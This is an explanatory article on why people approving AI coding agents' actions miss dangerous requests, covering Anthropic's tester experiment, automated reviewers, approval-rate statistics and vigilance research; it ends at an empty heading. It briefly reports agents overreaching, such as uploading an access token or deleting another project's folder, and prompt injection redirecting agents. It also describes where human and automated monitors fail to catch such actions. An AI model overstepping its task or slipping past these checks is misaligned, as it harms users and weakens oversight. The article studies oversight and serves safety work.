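# Why human approvers miss buried danger in AI agent action requests

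## What is a person asked to judge when an AI agent requests approval?

Human approval is a safety practice for AI agents, which are software that acts on a person's behalf. Before an agent runs a command, changes a file or sends a message, it pauses and displays the action, and a person allows or denies it. The practice has spread with AI coding tools. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of respondents used AI agents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

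Asking people for approval protects them only if they deny harmful actions, and often they don't. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, showed one dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% of them denied it (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Experiments of this kind date mostly from 2025 and 2026, but psychologists have spent much longer studying the related problem of why radiologists overlook tumours and baggage screeners overlook weapons.

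### From proposal to execution

An AI agent combines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with ordinary software that can carry out actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, uses much the same definition. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool, such as a file editor, and gives details such as which file to change and how. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call.

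One of an agent's most powerful tools is the shell, a program that passes typed instructions to the operating system. A single shell command can list files, install a program, delete a folder or copy data to another machine. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any sign in the code the agent hands over. Reviewing the code afterwards therefore can't replace checking the action itself.

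The approval request comes after the model makes a tool call and before the call is executed. In Claude Code, the program surrounding the model applies the permission rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. Instructions to the model influence what it attempts but not what the program allows. If the approver says yes, the command runs and the model receives the output. A refusal blocks the command and normally ends the agent's turn, unless the approver gives a reason, in which case the agent receives the reason and continues.

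In an ordinary case, a developer has asked the agent to repair a login page, and the agent has edited some files. A box titled "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell) then appears, with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question of whether to proceed. The approver can say yes, say yes and not be asked again about such commands, say yes and switch to automated review, or say no. Running the tests is a normal part of the repair, so yes is almost certainly the right answer.

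Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a dangerous request, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, stored on the user's own computer or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. An approver would recognise that the command concerned old branches, which the user had asked to clean up. But the instruction was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

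The approver has to work out what the action will do and compare that with what they authorised. Practitioners describe their reasoning in similar terms. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, familiarity with the agent, and the environment in which it ran. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 67.3% were less willing to grant a request that did not match the task. These rules of thumb work when the approver can see the scope and the risk, which is not always the case.

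### Settings that decide when a person is asked

The strictest common setting requires a person to approve almost every action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, only reading runs without approval in Claude Code's Manual mode, while most file edits, shell commands and network connections require it.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks less often by default because it works in a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can do little damage. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the agent can read files, edit within its working folder and run routine commands there, but must ask before it goes beyond that boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under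 manual approval, though actions like these are often mundane, such as a network call or a simple script.

People can also decide in advance by setting standing rules that allow, forbid or require approval for a whole kind of action. Claude Code checks the forbidding rules first, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission. Choosing "don't ask again" in the test-suite request creates a standing rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project, so the person decides on future requests before seeing them.

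An automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in the person's place, makes most of the remaining decisions. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is the default for interactive terminal sessions in current releases. Codex offers a similar reviewer, but by default the user reviews requests. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the person. Some settings almost never ask, and Anthropic recommends them only for isolated machines where the agent cannot cause damage.

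Permission labels can be misleading. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". They also found that users often had to choose between a stream of requests and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or adjust.

The setting also affects prevalence, the share of requests that contain a danger, because it determines what the software filters out before anyone looks. A sandbox removes many of the harmless, routine requests that Manual mode would show, so two approvers who supervise the same agent on the same task can see quite different requests.

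### Where the danger lies

Sometimes an approver can see the danger just by reading the request, as when a one-line command would delete a named folder of family photographs.

In other cases the danger lies deep inside a long request. An agent may propose an eighty-line setup script that installs tools, creates folders and, near the end, empties a directory that other projects also use. The approver can scroll through the whole script, but one who stops after the first ten lines never reaches that command. Researchers can describe this as attention truncation. Software does not necessarily spare people the longest requests. Claude Code analyses commands in order to let harmless read-only ones through, but in Manual mode it sends the person any command of more than 10,000 characters (several printed pages), because that is too long for it to analyse.

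The danger may also lie outside the request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command developers use to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The command names instructions stored in a project file but doesn't show them. In one project those instructions delete a folder of temporary files that the next build will recreate, while in another they delete the source code and its history. The approval request is identical in both cases, so a person can't tell them apart however carefully they read it. `npm test` has the same problem to a degree, since it runs whatever the project has stored under the name "test".

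Earlier steps can matter as much as stored scripts. Suppose a user has told an agent to keep customer data inside the company. The agent copies customer records into a report, and twenty steps later it requests approval to email the report to a supplier. The request contains a file name and an address, with no mention of customers. This is a cumulative violation, an action that looks allowed by itself but does something the user forbade because of earlier steps. To catch it, the approver has to remember the instruction and know that the report contains customer records.

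Most harmful requests can arise without anyone intending harm. An agent may make what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. It may also overreach, pursuing the right goal but going beyond the task the user gave. Anthropic's log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and the company warns that such behaviour is hard to spot because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. Outsiders can also redirect an agent from the user's task to their own by planting instructions in a web page or file that it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic also lists models that pursue goals of their own, but wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

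The danger can also come from the user's own request. Wu, Chen and colleagues took 682 test tasks from a benchmark named SABER. Of these, 275 involve planted instructions and 174 involve an agent's mistake on a reasonable request. In the remaining 233, the user explicitly asks for something that the state of the project makes dangerous. In those cases, whether an action matches the user's request is a poor test of its safety.

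### Catches, misses and the two numbers behind them

An approver's decision has four possible outcomes.

| | Approver denies | Approver allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous request** | Catch | Miss |
| **Harmless request** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task in which people search for cues that something is wrong. The theory assumes that dangerous and harmless cases produce overlapping impressions in the observer, as *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains. A harmless command can therefore look alarming, and a dangerous one can look routine. The observer responds "danger" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold.

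Two separate quantities follow from this. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a person can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, whatever their readiness to say "danger". The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person demands before saying it. Let H be the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that the approver denies, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the approver denies. Then

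d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

*Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, also uses these standard formulas. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, while a higher c means fewer alarms, both correct and false, and so more misses.

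Suppose three people each judge 100 dangerous and 100 harmless requests.

| Approver | Dangerous requests denied | Harmless requests denied | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Carla | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Ben and Carla have the same catch rate, but for different reasons. Ben can tell dangerous requests from routine ones as well as Ana can, but he demands more evidence before he objects. If he became more suspicious, he would catch what she catches. Carla has trouble telling the two kinds of request apart. Greater suspicion would raise her catch rate too, but it would also cause many more false alarms, so she needs better information or more skill. An experiment that reports only catch rates cannot distinguish Ben's problem from Carla's.

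Ben's reluctance to object can be reasonable. If ten requests in a thousand are dangerous, Ana catches about eight of them and wrongly stops about 158 harmless ones, while Ben catches five and wrongly stops about 20. Someone with work to finish may well prefer Ben's record, and people tend to set a higher criterion when dangerous requests are rare.

If an approver allows everything, H and F are both zero and their z values are infinite, so researchers usually add half a count to the empty cells. With 100 requests of each kind, this gives a d′ of 0 and a c of about 2.6. The approver may never have looked at the requests, so a d′ of 0 does not show that they were unable to recognise danger. Missing information can also reduce d′ to zero. An approver who sees only `make clean && make` must deny the safe and destructive versions equally often, however attentive they are.

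### How far the comparison with inspectors holds

Like radiologists and baggage screeners, approvers judge a long series of cases, most of them harmless, in search of a target that seldom appears. They often get no sign that they have missed one, because the bag goes onto the plane or the command runs, and the next case arrives. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which concerns people who label data for AI systems, also draws on research into rare targets at airport checkpoints and in the clinic.

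The comparison with X-ray screening is weaker when the material is text. A screener can look straight at a dark shape in the corner of an X-ray image, but people read a script more or less in order, and its last line has no distinctive shape to draw their attention. Findings about where people look in images may therefore not apply to scripts.

What counts as dangerous also varies more than it does in baggage screening. A gun is a threat in any suitcase, but the same deletion can be the purpose of one task and a disaster in another. People disagree about which actions are risky even when they have time to study them. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some apparent misses will therefore be differences of opinion.

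The biggest difference between a developer supervising an agent and a baggage screener is that approval requests interrupt the developer's own work, whereas screening is the screener's job. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Denying a request delays the developer's work further, since the agent may stop or look for another route, while a screener who opens a suitcase delays someone else.

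Unlike screeners, approvers can also remove the checkpoint when it annoys them. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated Codex users who switched to full access or wrote very broad standing rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python".

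## How often do approvers catch a dangerous request?

An approver who leaves the checkpoint in place still has to recognise a dangerous request. Anthropic measured how often people do so in an experiment published in its 7 August 2026 announcement that auto mode, its automated reviewer, would become the default in Claude Code.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment created only for the study, not on their own code or projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered approval requests.

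Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it could do no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers denied the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

With so many testers, chance has little effect on the result. The standard error of a proportion p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 1.06 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. That range accounts only for chance in which testers took part, so other people in other settings could behave quite differently.

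The catch rate was lower later in a session. About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early denied it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track the same people over time. The comparison is fair if the command's position was random, but Anthropic does not say in its report whether it was.

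Anthropic does not give the size of the late group either, but the overall average limits how large it could have been. If testers at every stage did no better than 17%, the late group included at most about 28% of them, or about 300 people. A 5% denial rate would then mean at most about 15 denials, so the late figure is rough. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is too large to dismiss as noise unless the group was very small.

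### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people denied 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtracting the 6 from the 143 commands that people denied, or the 800 from the 937 that auto mode blocked, leaves 137 that both caught, so the published counts are consistent.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
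|---|---|---|---|
| **Person denied** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company ran a command only when both the person and the reviewer allowed it, the two checks would stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stops 89.0%. Adding a person therefore gains 0.6 percentage points, but requires someone to answer every request in every session.

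People and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, so adding human review helped less than the human catch rate alone would suggest. People denied 13.6% of all the commands. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, but they caught 6. Some of those commands may have looked less alarming to both people and software.

However, the 89.6% comes from combining two separate sets of answers, and no tester worked alongside the reviewer. People might read a request less carefully if they know software has already checked it, or more carefully if they see only a handful of requests a day.

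The calculation also depends on the reviewer catching 89% of dangerous actions, but its catch rate varies greatly with the kind of action. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, auto mode missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An earlier Anthropic test on production traffic, cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones.

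*Measuring the Permission Gate* used deliberately ambiguous tasks, which made clear what the user wanted but not how far the agent was allowed to go. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, across the paper's 128 scenarios, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because some file edits never went through the reviewer.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found an even lower rate by a different standard, which was whether a step went beyond what the user had previously allowed. The researchers identified 291 such steps in 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project's folder deleted a folder belonging to another project. Auto mode stopped 6 of the 291 steps, or 2.1%. The researchers do not consider this a defect, because auto mode judges whether an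 action is risky in itself and does not track the limits of a user's earlier permissions.

A person may help much more in such cases than Anthropic's table suggests, because the user knows which project they meant and the reviewer may not. But none of these tests included human judgments of the same ambiguous actions, so they do not establish how many a person would catch.

### What the 13.6% figure supports

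The testers had little reason to protect the projects they worked on, because they lost nothing by approving a wrong deletion. A developer who makes that mistake at work may lose a week of effort. Some testers may also have reasoned, correctly, that no command could do much harm in an environment built only for a study. Developers at work might therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous requests.

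Other features of the study would raise the figure. People who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the request to delete old branches, recorded in Anthropic's incident log, fitted what the user had asked for. Anthropic did not measure any of these effects, so the rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic says little about who the testers were, describing them as professional testers in the article and as developers in the chart caption. The difference matters because someone who seldom uses a shell may read a destructive command carefully and still not recognise the danger. The report does not include the commands, so readers can't judge how much expertise recognising them required.

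Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result is consistent with two very different groups of testers. Perhaps about 14% of testers would catch almost any dangerous command and the rest would catch almost none, in which case an organisation could do well by finding the careful people. Or perhaps every tester had roughly a 14% chance of catching any given command. An organisation would then gain more from adding a second approver, because two people who each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would have distinguished these cases, although catching the first might have made people more alert to the rest.

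The missing false-alarm rate is a more serious gap, because readers can't calculate d′ or c without it. The table below shows what the same catch rate would mean under three assumed false-alarm rates. The middle row uses 3% because Claude Code users in general reject about 3% of permission requests.

| If testers denied this share of harmless requests | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
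| 13.6% | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Testers in the top row would be like Ben, who recognises danger but seldom objects. Those in the bottom row would provide no more protection than refusing requests at random.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since a low human catch rate supported the product change it was announcing. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which offers some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose the commands and the setting. The gap between auto mode and people is 75 percentage points, so the conclusion that auto mode does better on such commands does not depend on the details of those choices, but the exact human catch rate is much more sensitive to them.

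Records of real use offer a partial check, since those users had something to lose. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

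That comparison supports auto mode, but users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have given their agents riskier work. The figures also count harm that occurred and leave out dangerous requests that people denied, so they can't be used to calculate how often people catch dangerous requests.

Published criticism has focused on the automated reviewer. Software developer Simon Willison (2026), writing in *Simon Willison's Weblog* the day after the announcement, accepted that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. But Willison noted that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Willison preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

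### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

In two smaller experiments, people caught a far larger share of dangerous requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or denied every action in an assistant's simulated day and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers saw a conventional approval request for each action and denied 45% of the unsafe ones.

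Both experiments also recorded how often people denied legitimate actions, so d′ and c can be estimated from the overall rates.

| | Catch rate | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests denied | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13.6% | 1 per session | not reported | unknown | unknown |
| Hossain and colleagues | 45.0% | 6 of 12 | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Yan | 59.6% | 7 of 18 | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.7 |

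The smaller samples make these rates less precise. If the 120 decisions about unsafe actions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues are treated as independent, the interval is roughly 36% to 54%. The real uncertainty is greater because the same 20 people made all the decisions. Even so, sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap from 13.6%.

The most obvious difference between the studies is the share of requests that were dangerous. It was half in one experiment and 39% in another, but below 2% for a tester in Anthropic's study who had answered 50 harmless requests. People who keep meeting dangerous requests have good reason to expect another. If Anthropic's testers denied about 1% of harmless requests, their d′ would have been 1.2, almost the same as that of the volunteers Hossain and colleagues tested. The whole difference between those two catch rates could then come from a reluctance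 to object.

The participants also had different tasks. Hossain and colleagues asked people to act as reviewers, and Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish, and the approval requests interrupted it. In this respect, they were more like a developer using an agent.

Wording may also have affected the catch rates. Yan described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Understanding a request to buy a $25 airport lounge pass takes no technical knowledge, whereas understanding a shell command does. However, the conventional request that Hossain and colleagues used gave only a short description without the exact details, and people still caught 45%, so a request does not need to be detailed to get a higher catch rate than Anthropic's.

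The experiments also defined harm differently, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. 30 of 34 people approved that call, and many of them may have considered it helpful. Excluding it raises the catch rate to about 68% for the other six actions. Anthropic's testers faced commands that the company considered clearly dangerous, which should have been easier to catch.

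Session length explains little of the gap. Yan's participants answered 18 requests, and those of Hossain and colleagues answered 12 after two practice trials, so neither group had much time to tire. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. The lack of real consequences explains the gap no better, because the other two experiments were simulations too.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of how rare danger is from the effect of what people know about their task. In the experiment, 303 people completed everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. The participants did not know that the study concerned security. Every task contained a manipulation, yet only 8.6% of participants noticed something questionable when their only warning was a notice at the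 start. With an alert that interrupted the work, 25% did.

Li and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual and counted "unsure" as noticing, so these percentages are not catch rates. The other experiments recorded decisions to allow or deny an action. Some of the manipulations were also harder to see than a dangerous command on the screen. Still, the result shows that people absorbed in a task can overlook harm that is present every time, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain Anthropic's low figure.

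## Does a 97 percent approval rate mean that people have stopped reading?

Companies rarely plant dangerous commands in their customers' real work, so most of what they know about approvers comes from approval rates. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests. In August it put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex. But if nearly all requests are harmless, someone who reads every word will also approve nearly all of them.

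### Rejected plans and switched-off requests

Users don't approve everything their agents propose. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely.

However, a plan also gives people more to object to. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but few people care how an agent lists a folder. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial products, ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things agents ask people to approve. The typical request, a raw command on a single line, is among the least informative.

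Many users have arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed every command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

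A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. These figures are better evidence that people have stopped reading than the 97% approval rate is, because people can't read requests they aren't shown.

They also make the rise from 93% to 97% harder to interpret. Standing rules remove mostly routine requests, and the least patient users drop out of the count when they switch approval off. The remaining requests should therefore be riskier and the remaining approvers more careful, which should raise the rejection rate, but it fell from 7% to 3%. Approvers may have become less critical, or newer models may have made fewer requests that needed rejecting. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

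OpenAI's staff describe similar behaviour among Codex users. Trębacz and colleagues add that users approve commands they don't fully understand because of lack of expertise, fatigue or both. They give no estimate of how often this happens.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had set actions to run without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, an approval request showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files. The researchers collected only cases that went wrong, so their counts can't measure how much risk skipping approval adds.

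People who turn off approval don't always stop paying attention, though. An earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions behind them. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that they had switched from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. That suits a badly written function, which the developer can fix, but is much less useful against a deletion, which may finish before anyone can stop it.

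### Two approvers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. A careful approver catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly denies 20 harmless requests. A second approver reads nothing and denies 24 requests at random.

| | Careful approver | Random approver |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Dangerous requests caught, of 5 | 4 | 0.12 on average |
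| Harmless requests denied, of 995 | 20 | about 24 |
| d′ | 2.9 | 0 |

The random approver has about one chance in nine of catching any of the five dangerous requests, but has the same approval rate as the careful approver. A perfect approver, who denied only those five, would approve 99.5%, more than either of them.

The arithmetic works this way whenever danger is rare. If p is the prevalence, H the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

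approval rate = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F

If 0.5% of requests are dangerous, the share of them that an approver catches hardly affects the approval rate. An approver who denies 2% of harmless requests approves 98.0% of all requests if they miss every dangerous one, and 97.5% if they catch every one. The approval rate mainly reflects how often the approver denies harmless requests. A 97% approval rate would prove that an approver had missed dangerous requests only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous, because someone who denies 3% of requests couldn't then have denied all the dangerous ones.

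A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer has stopped reading. OpenAI's automated reviewer examines every request that reaches it, and it approved 713 of 720 actions, or 99%, in the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published. That is a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. On separate sets of artificial test cases, the same reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that overreached and 99.3% of those that followed planted instructions.

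### What hospital records add

To find out whether people are approving the right things, someone has to review their individual decisions. Researchers have done this for hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors when they order a drug that might be unsafe for the patient. Doctors usually override these warnings.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 warnings from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul, sampled from 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records and judged each warning and the doctor's response to it. The doctors had overridden 92.9% of the warnings, almost exactly the rate at which Claude Code users were approving requests in March 2026. The reviewers considered 92.4% of the responses appropriate, because only 28 of the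 382 warnings were relevant to the patient. But the doctors had ignored 15 of those 28.

So a group of professionals could be right more than nine times in ten and still miss over half of the relevant warnings. They were still far more likely to heed relevant warnings (46%) than irrelevant ones (2% to 4%, depending on how six unclear cases are counted). That gives a d′ between 1.7 and 1.9, close to what volunteers achieved in the smaller experiments on agent approval.

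The true figure may be lower. The researchers judged a warning's relevance partly by whether it had helped the doctor, which makes heeded warnings more likely to count as relevant. The reviewers also often disagreed about the responses, with a kappa of 0.28.

The doctors' first reactions were also much less discerning than their final decisions. According to the hospital's logs, they initially changed or dropped the order after 182 of the warnings, of which 7.7% were relevant, and left it alone after 200, of which 7.0% were relevant. Their final decisions were more discerning because over the next 48 hours they reinstated most of the orders they had dropped, nearly always after irrelevant warnings. A person approving an agent's command can't revise a first reaction in this way, because the command runs once they allow it.

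Results from other hospitals suggest that override rates are a poor way to rank people. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, a lower rate than in Seoul, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care in the United States, doctors overrode about 60% of drug interaction warnings, and reviewers judged 68.2% of the sampled overrides appropriate. The studies used different standards, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the doctors in Seoul overrode warnings most often and had the highest share of overrides judged appropriate.

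Researchers can also check whether responses vary with the stakes, which would be a sign of attention that they can look for without judging each case. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 warnings in an emergency department. Doctors overrode 57% of warnings about the most severely ill patients and 69% about the least ill. Pure reflex would not produce that pattern, though the warnings may have differed between the two groups. Anthropic could run a similar check by comparing rejection rates for commands that delete files and commands that only list them.

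### Long watches and repeated messages

Psychologists have identified two ways attention can fade during work like this. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection during prolonged watching, and habituation is a weakening response to a message someone has seen many times. An approver could suffer from both, but the remedies should differ. Rest should relieve the vigilance decrement. Habituation can build up over months even when sessions are short and the approver is well rested, but it should ease when the message changes.

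Research on the vigilance decrement began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British aircrews missed German submarines on their radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test. Participants watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported its rare double jumps. Over two hours, their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

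Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025). Urging people to pay attention did nothing. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

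Approving an agent's actions differs from Mackworth's task in two ways that should help the approver. The double jump was over in an instant and came with no prompt to look, whereas an approval request appears with a prompt and stays on the screen until someone answers. The psychologist Donald Broadbent, whose work Klein and Feltmate review, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals persist in this way. If that holds for approval requests, the classic vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for misses. However, an approver who clicks within a second sees the request almost as briefly as Mackworth's participants saw the double jump.

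Researchers have long disagreed about what declines during a watch. Early experiments by Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal (a higher criterion, in signal detection theory) but could recognise one as well as before (unchanged sensitivity). Other experiments from the same period found a loss of sensitivity, and an analysis of 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992 found such losses across a wide variety of tasks.

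Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why the dispute has been so hard to settle. As people catch fewer signals, false alarms should increase if they have become less able to recognise a signal, and decrease if they have become more reluctant to report one. But in most vigilance experiments people already raise almost no false alarms, so the number can't fall much further and the two explanations look the same. Approval of agent actions has the same problem because people deny so few harmless requests.

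People may also stop looking part of the time. Klein and Feltmate point out that such lapses reduce both catches and false alarms, and that in the data they resemble a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Ana, the imaginary approver, denied 84% of dangerous requests and 16% of harmless ones. If she reads only three requests in ten and approves the rest unseen, she denies 25% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. Her d′ appears to fall from 2.0 to 1.0 and her criterion to rise from 0 to 1.2, although she is as perceptive and cautious as before whenever she reads.

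Some recent experiments separate lapses from the other two changes by varying how obvious the signal is, because a person who isn't looking misses even the most obvious signals. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the first of these experiments found all three changes during a watch, but later ones replicated only the reluctance to respond and the lapses.

Some evidence on habituation comes from computer security, where people see the same warnings repeatedly. In a review of that literature, Salerno and colleagues note that repeated exposure can reduce attention to a warning and that the way a warning is presented affects how people respond.

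In a much larger study, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings shown to 112 clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York. The reminders concerned recommended care, such as vaccinations. If overload made clinicians ignore reminders, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative reminders should accept fewer. If clinicians were growing numb to a familiar message, they should accept a new reminder often at first and then less often.

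For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, and they were 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of new reminders also didn't follow the predicted decline. Of the six reminders the researchers could track from launch, only one peaked early and then fell, and that was a flu vaccination reminder, which becomes less relevant as the season goes on.

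Six reminders are too few for a strong test, and an earlier randomised trial cited by Ancker and colleagues had a different result. In that trial, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But acceptance may fall with repetition for reasons other than lost attention. A doctor who has already decided against a vaccine for a patient has good reason to dismiss the second reminder. In the New York data, clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later copies 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% for those who first accepted it.

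Much of an approver's work is repetitive. Someone who has checked `npm test` once can reasonably approve it ten more times with a glance. Approvers get into trouble when they give the same glance to a request that only resembles the earlier ones.

### What practitioners say about their own attention

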